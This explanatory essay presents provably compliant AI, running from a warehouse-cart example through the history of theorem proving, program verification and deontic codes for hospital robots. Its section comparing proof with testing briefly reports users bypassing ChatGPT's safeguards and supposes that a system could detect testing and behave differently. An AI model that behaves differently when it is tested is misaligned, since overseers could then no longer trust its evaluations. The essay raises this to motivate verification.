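# Requiring AI systems to prove that they meet a formal specification

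## What it means to require a proof of compliance

Designers who require a proof of compliance specify in a formal logic what an AI system may or must do. They accept the system, or an action it proposes, only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets this specification. A small program checks the proof. If the check fails, the system does not run or the action does not happen, however well the system has behaved before.

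Engineers were using automated provers on chip designs and critical software by 2000. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending the practice to AI systems of any power, and calls a system "provably compliant" if it provably meets its formal specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader term "guaranteed safe AI", which also covers weaker results, such as a proven upper bound on the probability of harm.

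A small example shows the parts. A cart carries boxes around a warehouse where people also walk, and it must not hit anyone. It travels at 2 m/s, about the pace of a slow jog. Its brakes slow it by 4 m/s², and its motor can speed it up by at most 1 m/s². Its controller, the software that picks the acceleration, makes a new choice every 0.1 s. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, so from 2 m/s the cart needs 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m to stop. Between choices it covers another 0.2 m, or 0.205 m at full acceleration.

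### Specification and model

"The cart must not hit a person" is an English sentence, and it leaves questions open. If someone walks into the cart while it stands still, has the cart hit them? A formal language removes the room for such questions. It is a notation with a fixed grammar and a fixed meaning for every expression, precise enough for a program to work with. A *specification* is a statement in a formal language of what a system must always, or must eventually, do. Write v(t) for the cart's speed at time t and d(t) for its distance from the nearest person. One possible specification is then:

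at every time t, if v(t) > 0, then d(t) > 0.

Under this version a cart that stands still is never at fault. Whether that is the right version is for people to decide.

The requirement above is a *safety property*, of the form "this never happens". A cart that never leaves its charging dock satisfies it, so designers usually also want a *liveness property*, of the form "this eventually happens", such as the cart reaching the loading bay. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves both kinds for wheeled robots much like the cart, showing that they avoid collisions and can still reach waypoints and cross intersections.

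Software on its own cannot satisfy a specification about distances. The cart's software sends numbers to a motor and a brake, but whether the cart touches someone also depends on the brake, the floor and the person. So the designers also need an *environment model*, a mathematical description of the surroundings that the proof takes as given. Dalrymple and colleagues, among others, call it a world model. The cart's model contains the equations of motion, the limits on braking (4 m/s²) and acceleration (1 m/s²), the 0.1 s between choices, and some account of how people move.

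Nobody can write equations for how a warehouse worker will move, so Mitsch and colleagues let obstacles move in any continuous way, up to a known top speed. This deliberately includes motions no person would ever make. A model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is called an *overapproximation*, and anything that is safe in such a model is also safe in reality. The drawback is that a cart that has to be ready for such motions will brake more often than it needs to.

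Put the cart's controller and the model together and they allow a set of possible behaviours, one for each combination of choices by the controller and movements by the people. The cart satisfies the specification *relative to the model* if every behaviour in that set meets it. Mitsch and colleagues write statements of this kind as

F → [α] G

where F describes the starting conditions, α is a small program that describes control and physical motion together, and G is the condition the designers want. The formula is true if every run of α that starts where F holds leads to a state where G holds. Because α may repeat its cycle of choosing and moving any number of times, the formula covers a drive of any length. A formula like this, the exact statement that someone must prove before the cart may run, is the *obligation*.

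A proof of compliance holds only relative to a model of the system, and Mitsch and colleagues concede that formal verification cannot show whether that model is realistic. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that the field has typically assumed an accurate mathematical model, which nobody has for many complex systems. When the model includes chance, verification calculates the probability that the system meets the specification instead of giving a yes or no answer.

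### Why checking is easy and finding is hard

A *proof* here is a finite chain of steps in a formal language, each allowed by a fixed rule, that ends in the statement to be shown. Suppose we must prove that if the cart is going at most 2 m/s now, it will be going at most 2.1 m/s at the controller's next decision, 0.1 s later. Let v be the speed now and a the acceleration over that interval, so that the new speed is v + 0.1a. The rules let us multiply both sides of an inequality by the same positive number and add two inequalities.

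1. v ≤ 2 (given)
2. a ≤ 1 (given by the model)
3. 0.1a ≤ 0.1 (line 2, multiplied by 0.1)
4. v + 0.1a ≤ 2.1 (lines 1 and 3, added)

To check line 4, a program adds the left sides of lines 1 and 3, adds their right sides, and compares the result with line 4. It doesn't need any information about carts. If the last number were changed to 2.05, the program would reject the proof, because 2 plus 0.1 is not 2.05.

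Finding the four lines, unlike checking them, requires choosing among many permitted moves. The rules allow line 3, but they also allow multiplying line 1 by seven, or adding lines 1 and 2 unchanged to get v + a ≤ 3, which is true but doesn't help. If ten moves are available at every line, there are a hundred ways to make two moves and 10²⁰ ways to make twenty. Mathematicians have procedures that find the answer directly for inequalities this simple, but no such general procedure exists for richer mathematics, so a person or program has to search. Tegmark and Omohundro note that, for proofs in general, the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the length allowed. Checking is much easier. A checker for Metamath, a system that can express all of mainstream mathematics, takes 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

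A program of this sort is a *proof checker*. People (and now AI models) write most formal proofs, along with the definitions and statements they rely on, in software called a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. The checker inside a proof assistant is called the *kernel*, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that in Lean every proof has to pass through it before it counts. Users need a checker to be *sound*, meaning that whatever it accepts does follow from the assumptions. Checkers have had bugs, which is one reason to keep them small and to run several.

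Finding a proof can take much longer than checking it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. He had worked on it with the company's model Claude for about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that two independently written checkers accepted all of it, one in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 processor threads and the other in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64. Lean's own kernel, which uses a single thread, was still checking the exported proof when Sutherland posted his results. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of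 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) one day after its release.

Nobody had read the proof by then, and nobody needed to, but people did have to read the statement it proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities separately checked whether the theorem at the end of those 17 million lines was the Riemann Hypothesis, by comparing it with a definition that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They needed to do this because a proof checker would also have accepted a valid proof of some other statement. For an AI system, the specification takes the place of that statement, and people need to check it with the same care.

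### Proof against testing

Testers usually check whether a cart is safe by driving it. They set a starting position, stand a dummy in the aisle, run the cart and see what happens. Each run covers one case. Even if the controller could only brake or accelerate, it would make 600 choices in one minute of driving. That allows 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 181 digits, for each position of the dummy.

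A proof deals with all of them through an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. If a person is standing still, a suitable invariant is that the distance to the person exceeds the cart's current braking distance. It holds when the cart starts from rest with nobody touching it. Braking preserves it because the gap and the braking distance then shrink at the same rate. Acceleration could break it, so the controller must first test a condition, called a *guard*, and may accelerate only if the guard holds. A proof that braking and guarded acceleration both preserve the invariant therefore shows that it holds after any number of choices. Mitsch and colleagues keep speeds, braking rates and delays as symbols instead of fixing values such as 2 m/s, so one proof covers a whole family of robots.

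Mathematicians insist on the same distinction. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) explained that a proof of the hypothesis has to account for all the relevant zeros, so a collection of examples that fit is not enough.

Testing AI systems has problems besides the number of cases to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users bypassed ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. They also note that a test result holds only while conditions stay the same. A million safe miles by a self-driving car are weaker evidence about the next million if human drivers learn to push in front of it. A system could also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and more testing of the same kind would not rule this out.

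Testing is still necessary because it uses the real floor and the real brakes. If oil on the floor cuts the cart's braking to 2 m/s², its stopping distance doubles to one metre, and even a flawless proof that assumes 4 m/s² gives no protection. An afternoon of test drives might well reveal the problem. Mitsch and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary, which seems right, because tests can expose a false model and proofs cover the cases that nobody thought to try.

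### What sets the method apart from training and filtering

Much of the work on making AI systems behave goes into training, which adjusts a neural network until its outputs fit human preferences better. Tegmark and Omohundro call this valuable but inadequate for human safety, especially when so much open-source AI is available for malicious use, and they ask for designs that stay safe even against a hostile AI system. Training alone leaves people relying on the system itself to behave well. Requiring a proof shifts that reliance to the proof and its checker. The checker's verdict depends only on the proof, not on how the training turned out or whether the system is trustworthy. Training is still useful, since a well-trained model may be far better at finding proofs.

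Rules that only filter outputs are closer to the idea and easier to confuse with it. A filter might block any chatbot message that contains a listed phrase, or any command to the cart above a set speed. Designers can even prove that such a filter works as written, but the proven property concerns only inputs and outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with properties that relate inputs to *outcomes*, which require an environment model. A cart can obey the rule "never command more than 2 m/s" and still run someone over, because whether it hits a person depends on the warehouse as well as the software. The cart's guard is also a filter, since it blocks some commands, but somebody has proved, relative to the model, that blocking those commands is enough to prevent the collision.

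### What the proof can be about

The most ambitious proofs concern a whole program. For the cart, that means all the software on board, from route planning to the code that drives the brakes. One proof then covers every run and can accompany the program wherever it is used. But everything in the program has to be open to logical analysis. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that such programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy for formal verification. They would use neural networks to discover the algorithms and write the code, and then run that code.

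A proof about a controller requires less. Mitsch and colleagues verify only the part that chooses how the robot moves. In their simplest model, this controller can brake, stay stopped if already stopped, or accelerate if the distance to the obstacle passes a test. A route planner of any design, even one that is erratic or impossible to interpret, can sit above such a controller, provided that software checks its choices against the same conditions while the robot runs. A bad planner can make the robot slow or useless, but in the model it cannot cause a collision.

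The narrowest proofs concern one proposed action, such as "accelerate at 1 m/s² for the next 0.1 s". Tegmark and Omohundro suggest demanding them even from AI systems that nobody understands. The proof must show both that the cart touches nobody during that tenth of a second and that it can still stop in time afterwards. Otherwise, the next obligation may have no proof. At ten choices a second, the cart has 0.1 s to produce and check each proof. It can instead fall back on braking, which needs no new proof if the designers have shown in advance that it is always safe. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), an overview of verification techniques, nevertheless recommends verification at run time for cases where no adequate model exists at design time.

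### The order of the work

Whichever of these the proof concerns, someone must first write the specification. The next step is an environment model that includes every quantity the specification mentions. Together, the specification and the model determine what must be proved. A person, a search program or an AI model then produces a proof, and a checker accepts or rejects it. Accepting a proof does not by itself control the cart, so some mechanism has to enforce the result while the system runs and keep unproven actions from reaching the motor.

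The proof concerns d, the true distance to a person, but the cart's sensors provide only pixels or laser returns. Estimating the quantities in the specification from this raw data is called *perception*. If the camera software mistakes a crouching worker for a box on the far shelf, the cart drives into him even though the proof is still valid.

The final task is to judge how far the result can be trusted. That depends on the *trusted base*, which is everything unproved that must be right for the guarantee to hold, including the specification, the model, the checker and the hardware. For the cart, it includes the figure of 4 m/s² for the brakes, which someone has to measure.

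## From theorem provers to programs that come with proofs

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, one of the first programs that could find proofs. Newell and Simon conceived it in December 1955, according to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*. It worked in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Its inventors tried it on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems there. It found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*.

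The Logic Theorist worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "if A then B" and then tried to prove A. Newell and Simon first described the program in *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), which contrasts rules of thumb like this one, or *heuristics*, with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily ran. Heuristics can miss a proof that exists, but they leave far fewer moves to try.

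John McCarthy wanted a program that would also act on what it proved. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), first presented at a symposium in 1958, proposes an "advice taker" that holds its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and deduces further sentences from them. When a deduced sentence is an imperative, the program carries it out. In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. Given sentences about where the desk, the car and the airport are, and about what walking and driving achieve, the program should deduce that he should walk to the car.

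McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, turned the proposal into two designs. Their "reasoning program" searches for a strategy that it can prove will solve its problem, then executes it. Their "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me", checks a proof instead of searching for a strategy. An experimenter gives it the steps of a proof that it ought to do something, and it acts if they are correct. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal has much the same structure, with an untrusted AI system in the experimenter's place. McCarthy and Hayes also considered breeding an intelligent program by mutation and selection. They thought this dangerous because the designer might not understand how the resulting program worked and could lose control of it.

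### Resolution

The advice taker's sentences are about objects and places, so it needed a richer logic than the Logic Theorist's. The usual choice is *first-order logic*, which adds variables and the phrases "for every" and "there exists". Logicians had designed its rules for people, keeping each step small enough for a reader to grasp at once. Robinson (1965), in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle*, pointed out that a computer has no such limit. A rule for a computer only has to be sound and let a program check whether it was applied correctly. Robinson found a single rule, *resolution*, that is enough for all of first-order logic.

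Suppose the cart must stop in any aisle that has a person in it, and there is a person in aisle 3. Resolution works on *clauses*, which are simple statements joined by "or" (∨), any of which may have a "not" (¬) in front. "If there is a person in aisle x, the cart must stop there" becomes "either there is no person in aisle x, or the cart must stop there":

1. ¬Person(x) ∨ Stop(x)
2. Person(3)

To resolve two clauses, the program looks for a statement that appears plain in one and negated in the other. Person(x) and Person(3) are not yet the same statement, but they become the same if x is 3. The program makes that substitution throughout, deletes the matching pair, and joins whatever remains:

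3. Stop(3)

*Unification* means finding the least specific substitution that makes two statements match, and Robinson gave an algorithm for it that always finishes. A resolution prover uses the rule to look for contradictions. To prove Stop(3), it adds the negation, ¬Stop(3), and resolves that with line 3. The result is an empty clause, which shows that the negation cannot be true.

Earlier provers had to try different substitutions for the variables, usually by generating all the possible objects in order of complexity. Robinson gave a pair of clauses that resolution refutes in one step, where the older method would first have to generate more than 10⁶⁰ terms. He also proved that resolution is *complete*, meaning that if a set of clauses is contradictory, some chain of resolutions from it ends in the empty clause. But the chain can be arbitrarily long, and if the theorem doesn't follow,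 the search may never end. Robinson called the plain procedure "quite inefficient" and ended his paper with ways to prune the search.

### Reading a plan off a proof

Cordell Green, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), used resolution to decide what a robot should do. The robot, later known as Shakey, was a wheeled cart with a television camera, a range-finder and bumpers. It had no arms, so it could only move things by pushing them. In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, Green (1969) uses a theorem prover to determine whether any state of the world satisfies the goal, and takes the plan from the proof.

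To see how, suppose a block stands at place a and we want it at place d. The cart can push it from a to b, from b to c and from c to d. (Green's own introductory example has two pushes.) Write At(a, s) for "the block is at a in state s", and push(a, b, s) for the state that results if the cart pushes the block from a to b in state s. With s₀ as the starting state, the axioms are:

- At(a, s₀)
- for every s, if At(a, s) then At(b, push(a, b, s))
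- for every s, if At(b, s) then At(c, push(b, c, s))
- for every s, if At(c, s) then At(d, push(c, d, s))

The theorem to prove is "there exists an s such that At(d, s)". The prover starts from its negation, that the block is not at d in any state. Green added an extra term to this clause, the "answer literal", which plays no part in the reasoning but records every substitution made for s. The proof runs as follows.

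| Clause | Resolved with | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| ¬At(d, s) | (negated theorem) | s |
| ¬At(c, s) | push from c to d | push(c, d, s) |
| ¬At(b, s) | push from b to c | push(c, d, push(b, c, s)) |
| ¬At(a, s) | push from a to b | push(c, d, push(b, c, push(a, b, s))) |
| empty clause | starting position | push(c, d, push(b, c, push(a, b, s₀))) |

The last entry, read from the inside out, is the plan: push from a to b, then from b to c, then from c to d. The proof derives these pushes in reverse order. The same proof that produces the plan also shows that it reaches the goal, provided the axioms are true.

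Green's program, QA3, also solved a puzzle in which a monkey has to push a box under some bananas, climb on it and reach for them, generating only 28 clauses. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one, was harder. With well-chosen axioms, QA3 solved the three-disc version after generating 98 clauses, but many of the axiom systems people tried gave no solution, and the four-disc version could be much harder.

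Green did not expect the axioms to be true of the real robot. The floor was uneven and the cart had no grip on the things it pushed, so a block would rarely end up exactly where the proof predicted. His remedy was for the robot to plan, push, look at where the block had gone, and plan again from there, and he hoped that this process would converge. A proof used this way helps the robot choose its next action but doesn't guarantee the result.

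### The frame problem

If there is a second block in the room, at place e, it is obviously still there after the cart pushes the first block from a to b, but the axioms don't imply this. They give its location only in state s₀, and push(a, b, s₀) is a different state. Somebody has to add an axiom that pushing the first block leaves the second where it was, another that it leaves the door open, and another that it leaves the lights on. With 20 kinds of action and 100 kinds of fact, this could take nearly 2,000 axioms. McCarthy and Hayes named this the *frame problem*.

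Green could shorten the list with an axiom stating that pushing an object leaves every other object in place, but this does not necessarily shorten the proof. If a plan of three pushes depends on the positions of 50 other blocks, the prover still has to establish 150 times that a block has not moved. The axiom is also false, as Green pointed out, because a pushed object may bump into another one.

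SRI's next planner, STRIPS, took the effects of actions out of the logic. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, had two complaints about Green's system. It mixed the search for a sequence of actions with the search for proofs about any one state, and this made both grossly inefficient. They considered the frame axioms an even more serious drawback. In STRIPS, a state is a list of formulas with no mention of time, and each action has a precondition, a *delete list* and an *add list*. For a push from a to b these might be:

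- precondition: the block is at a and the robot is at a
- delete: the block is at a; the robot is at a
- add: the block is at b; the robot is at b

Applying the action removes the formulas on the delete list and adds those on the add list. All other formulas carry over, so no one has to prove that the second block is still at e.

STRIPS still used a theorem prover, QA3 at first, but only to check whether a precondition or the goal followed from the formulas describing a single state. It chose among actions by looking for one that would reduce the difference between the current state and the goal, a method borrowed from the General Problem Solver, another program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. SRI switched its robot from Green's approach to STRIPS when it rebuilt the system. Fikes and Nilsson later wrote that research on automatic planning followed the STRIPS formulation for many years.

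STRIPS was faster than Green's system and became the most successful planner of its day, but it no longer proved that its plans would work. Green's system derived the whole plan from the axioms by proof, whereas STRIPS gets from one state to the next using two lists that a designer wrote by hand. If the designer forgets to delete "the block is at a", the model will have the block in two places at once, and the planner may "prove" that an impossible plan works. The lists are therefore part of the trusted base. This was probably the right choice for a robot in a tidy laboratory.

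### Proofs about programs

Green's paper also contains the beginnings of the other line of work, proving programs correct. Let R(x, y) mean that y is a sorted version of the list x. A theorem prover can then do four jobs, depending on what it is asked to prove. Proving R(a, b) for two given lists checks that b is a sorted version of a. Proving that some y exists with R(a, y) sorts the list a. Proving R(x, g(x)) for every x verifies that a given program g sorts correctly. Proving that for every x there exists a y with R(x, y) produces a sorting program, because the prover has to construct y from x.

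Robert Floyd, in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), had already set out a method for verification. He attached a logical condition to each connection in a program's flowchart and asked for a proof, box by box, that if the condition before the box held, the condition after it would hold too. C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), made this into a small logic that works directly on program text. Its formulas are now usually written

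{P} S {Q}

and known as *Hoare triples*. The triple is true if, whenever P holds before the program S runs and S finishes, Q holds afterwards.

Suppose the cart's software stores its target speed as a whole number v, in tenths of a metre per second, so that the limit of 2 m/s is v = 20. This loop raises the target to the limit:

while v < 20 do v := v + 1

We want to show that if v is at most 20 at the start, it is exactly 20 at the end. Hoare's axiom for assignment tells us what must hold before v := v + 1 for a condition to hold after it: take the condition and write v + 1 wherever it has v. For v ≤ 20 this gives v + 1 ≤ 20, and for whole numbers that is the same as v < 20. So

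{v < 20} v := v + 1 {v ≤ 20}

is true, and v < 20 is exactly what the loop tests before each pass. The condition v ≤ 20 is therefore an invariant. Hoare's rule for loops then lets us conclude that when the loop ends, the invariant still holds and the test has failed. If v ≤ 20 and v is not less than 20, then v = 20.

This argument covers every starting value, including negative ones, and shows that the target never exceeds the limit while the loop runs. It does not show that the loop ends. To prove that it does, Floyd's method requires a quantity that gets smaller on every pass and cannot do so forever, such as 20 − v. Mitsch and colleagues prove the formula F → [α] G for their robots, which extends the same kind of claim from software to physical motion.

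Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger took up the fourth of Green's jobs, in which the proof produces the program. Suppose the cart has one speed limit a for the aisle and another limit b for its load, and needs a program that returns the lower one. The specification asks for a z with z ≤ a and z ≤ b that is equal to a or to b. To prove that such a z always exists, consider two cases. If a ≤ b, then z = a will do. Otherwise z = b will do. The program follows from the proof, with the split into cases as its test:

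if a ≤ b then a else b

Manna and Waldinger's *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1980) gives a general method for this. Each line of a proof has a column for the piece of program built so far, much like Green's answer literal, and a proof by induction gives a program that calls itself. A program built this way meets its specification by construction, but proofs are still hard to find. QA3 wrote a program that puts two numbers in order, but at first it could not produce a program for sorting a list in a reasonable time, even though Green had supplied the specification of a helper function and the right form of induction. It succeeded only after he reformulated the axioms.

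### LCF and the kernel

Proofs about real programs are long and mostly dull, so people wanted software to do the routine parts. But software that writes proofs can have bugs too. Robin Milner, who found a way to deal with this problem, built a proof checker called LCF at Stanford in 1972, naming it after the logic it used, the Logic for Computable Functions. The user typed in commands and the program recorded every step, so large proofs filled the computer's memory. The fixed set of commands was also hard to extend.

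Milner then moved to Edinburgh, where he and his colleagues rebuilt the system around a new programming language, ML. Michael Gordon, Milner and Christopher Wadsworth described the result in *Edinburgh LCF* (1979). In ML every value has a type, such as "number" or "text", and LCF added the type "theorem". The language allows only a small, fixed group of functions to create values of this type, and these functions implement the axioms and rules of the logic. For example, one function might take the theorems "if A then B" and "A" and return the theorem "B". It returns no theorem if its inputs don't match this pattern.

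Users could now write proof-finding programs as elaborate as they liked. Such a program may search for hours, use poor heuristics or contain mistakes, but it can produce a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions. A bug outside the kernel can therefore waste time but cannot create a false theorem, so long as the kernel and ML itself are correct. LCF also did not need to store the proof, because it checked each step immediately. Isabelle is a direct descendant of LCF. Rocq and Lean also rely on a kernel for the final check, but their kernels check completed proofs.

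The Missouri program checked somebody else's proof before acting, but McCarthy and Hayes did not explain how to combine a trustworthy checker with a powerful but unreliable source of proofs. LCF provided a way to do this, which is why researchers can now let neural networks write proofs even though the networks make many mistakes.

### Why logic lasted in verification and not in AI

In AI, the logic-based programme ran into a problem already visible in Green's work. Proofs got rapidly harder to find as problems grew, and more general axioms made the search harder still. Green considered giving the robot a general description of ramps and paths instead of a special rule for climbing a particular ramp, but warned that the theorem prover might then have to rederive a good part of mathematics or physics to solve a simple problem.

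The other obstacle was that someone had to write the axioms. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes the frame problem as a roadblock that early efforts to formalise common sense soon hit. Expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, had a similar problem. Many performed impressively in their own domain, but in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* McCarthy called them "brittle" because they lacked ordinary common sense and were hard to extend beyond their original scope. For some abilities, nobody knew what to write down. McCarthy and Hayes had observed in 1969 that ordinary language cannot express what people know about recognising a particular face. Systems that learn from examples do not need anyone to put this knowledge into words, and they eventually took over most of the field.

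People who verify programs and chips have an easier subject. A program is already a formal object, and its language (ideally) has exact rules for what each instruction does. Even the frame problem mostly disappears. Under Hoare's axiom, the instruction in the loop above changes v and leaves every other variable alone, because no other variable appears in it. This can fail when two names refer to the same piece of memory. But a programmer can at least find out which names those are, whereas nobody can list everything that a block might bump into on a warehouse floor.

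Proving designs correct also made more economic sense than planning by proof. A robot that plans by proof needs a new proof for every situation, whereas engineers can prove a chip's division circuit correct once and sell millions of copies. Mistakes in such circuits are also expensive. In 1994 a flaw in the Pentium processor's division unit led Intel to take a $475 million charge, and chip makers put more effort into formal verification afterwards. By 2009 researchers had produced machine-checked proofs of correctness for a working C compiler, CompCert, and an operating-system kernel, seL4.

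These proofs mostly stayed with the people who made the product. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee proposed sending the proof along with the program, so that a computer receiving code from a stranger could check the proof before running the code. They called this proof-carrying code.

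## Writing the specification

A computer can use a proof to decide whether to accept untrusted code only if someone has written down what the proof must show. Writing this specification can take most of the effort, as Google DeepMind has found. No proof can fully check the specification, because only people can judge whether it matches what they wanted.

### What to ask of the cart

The obvious requirement is that the cart never touches anyone:

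at every time t, d(t) > 0.

No controller can satisfy this formula. Suppose the cart is parked in a corner and a worker one metre away walks into it at 1 m/s. The cart has nowhere to go, and after one second d is zero. The model allows this, so the formula is false in the model and a sound checker will never accept a proof of it.

If nobody in the warehouse ever moved, the requirement would be reasonable, because the cart would be to blame for every collision. Mitsch and colleagues prove it for that case and call it *static safety*. For places where people walk about, they use *passive safety*, which applies only while the robot is moving:

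at every time t, if v(t) ≠ 0, then d(t) > 0.

To prove this, we need an invariant that leaves room for a person who is approaching. Let b be the cart's braking rate and V the top speed of a person, say 2 m/s. The cart takes v/b seconds to stop, and in that time a person can come V·v/b metres closer. The invariant is therefore:

if v ≠ 0, then d > v²/(2b) + V·v/b.

At 2 m/s the right-hand side is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 m. A parked cart satisfies the invariant whatever people do, so the worker who walks into it no longer invalidates the proof. While the cart brakes, the gap shrinks by at most v + V metres per second and the right-hand side falls at exactly that rate, so the gap stays larger than the right-hand side.

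Acceleration needs a guard that lets the cart speed up from 2 m/s only if the nearest person is more than about 2 m away. In the 0.1 s before the next decision, the cart would cover 0.205 m and reach 2.1 m/s, while the person could cover up to 0.2 m. At 2.1 m/s, the invariant requires another 1.6 m. Mitsch and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove the general version, for robots that drive along curves.

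Passive safety still permits a robot to "go kamikaze", as Mitsch and colleagues put it, by stopping where something can no longer avoid hitting it. Suppose a forklift is travelling at 3 m/s, its driver takes one second to react, and its brakes slow it at 3 m/s². It needs 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 m to stop. A cart that pulls out and stops 2 m in front of it satisfies passive safety, because the cart is standing still when the forklift hits it.

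*Passive friendly safety* closes this gap by making the robot leave others enough room to stop. Its formula must express that the forklift *can* stop, whatever the driver then does. The formula [α] G covers every run of α, so Mitsch and colleagues also use ⟨α⟩ G, which is true if at least one run of α leads to a state where G holds. If the driver has room to brake and doesn't, the robot is not to blame. They also define a version for robots with limited sensors, which excuses some collisions with things the robot could not see. Choosing among these formulas requires a non-mathematical judgment about who is responsible for what.

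### Invariants, time and duty

The simplest specifications are conditions that must hold at every moment and refer only to that moment, such as "if v ≠ 0, then d > 0". Engineers can prove them one step at a time with an invariant, as above. But such conditions cannot express that a delivery follows an order.

Amir Pnueli proposed a language for such requirements in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). *Temporal logic* adds operators that refer to the rest of a run. Two of them are □, "at every moment from now on", and ◇, "at some moment from now on". Passive safety becomes □(v ≠ 0 → d > 0), and a delivery requirement might be

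□(ordered → ◇delivered).

The order of the operators matters. □◇dock means that the cart will always visit its charging dock again, while ◇□dock means that it eventually stays there for good. ◇ sets no deadline, so a delivery would count however late it came. Extensions of the logic add time limits and probabilities, and can require, for example, that the chance of contact within an hour is below one in a million.

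Temporal formulas divide runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Once the cart has broken the rule □¬lane, "never enter the pedestrian lane", the formula is false and gives no guidance on what to do next. People's rules often do. *Deontic logic*, the logic of permission and obligation, has an operator for what ought to be the case:

Ought(¬lane), and lane → Ought(horn).

The cart ought to stay out of the lane, and if it is in the lane, it ought to sound its horn. An action is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. In the standard version of this logic, whatever is provable ought to be the case, and two further axioms govern obligations:

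- Ought(P → Q) → (Ought(P) → Ought(Q))
- Ought(P) → ¬Ought(¬P)

The second axiom rules out conflicting obligations. The cart can be in the lane even when Ought(¬lane) is true, so a proof about obligations establishes how the machine behaves only under the added assumption that it does what it ought to.

### The hospital robots

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello wanted to control robots this way, and began publishing their work on it in 2005. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) sets out their method. People choose a code of conduct, normally in English, and translate it into axioms. They add axioms about general matters, such as the order of events in time, and about the place where the robot works, such as a hospital's floor plan. The robot may take an action only if a proof from these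 axioms shows that the action is permitted. It must also do whatever is obligatory, as far as conflicts among the available actions allow. If the provers produce no result, the robot stops and asks its human overseers.

The method does not favour any moral theory. A hospital could use utilitarian rules for painkiller doses, weighing total benefit, and duty-based rules for mercy killing. Bringsjord and colleagues insist on proofs that resemble ordinary mathematical arguments, so that overseers can follow them. They consider resolution proofs impenetrable to almost everyone.

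Standard deontic logic does not represent agents, so they use a logic devised by the philosopher John Horty. Here, ought(R, P) means "robot R ought to see to it that P" and does(R, P) means "robot R sees to it that P".

Their example is set in an intensive care unit in an imagined 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. R1 could disconnect the patient without authorisation, to provide organs for five people on waiting lists (*term*). Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money (*delay*).

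The designers first rank the outcomes. The best is that R1 does not disconnect and R2 does not delay, written does(R1, ¬term) ∧ does(R2, ¬delay) → best. A delay alone is bad, a disconnection alone is worse, and both together are worst. The designers then write four candidate codes and use a prover to check whether the best outcome follows from each one.

| Code | What it requires | Does the best outcome follow? |
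|---|---|---|
| J | ought(R1, term) | no |
| O | ought(R2, ¬delay) | no |
| J* | everything in J, and ought(R2, delay) | no |
| O* | everything in O, and ought(R1, ¬term) | yes |

The proof for O* is short:

1. R2 ought not to delay the drug (from O, which O* includes).
2. R1 ought not to disconnect its patient (from O*).
3. R2 does not delay, and R1 does not disconnect (the robots meet these obligations).
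4. The best outcome follows (from line 3 and the ranking).

Code O fails because it has no rule for R1. The second patient gets the drug, but R1 may or may not disconnect the first, and the prover cannot rule either out. So the overseers install O*.

The proof depends mostly on line 3. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all obligations of an especially strict kind, and they leave it to a person working with an interactive prover to show that the obligations here are strict enough. The proof does not cover pumps, power cuts or mislabelled drugs. Most of the moral judgement is in the ranking of outcomes, which the designers wrote by hand. The example does show that software can compare codes of conduct by their consequences, and Arkoudas and Bringsjord had already implemented it.

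The hospital example is also very small. A real code would have to classify every action the robots can take. Bringsjord and colleagues guess that the code, background and floor plan together would need no more than four million formulas, which they thought theorem provers could already handle fast enough. They admit that more complex rules need a more expressive logic, which makes proofs slower to find. Even Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, that a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction, needs a more expressive logic than the hospital example uses.

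### When every option breaks a rule

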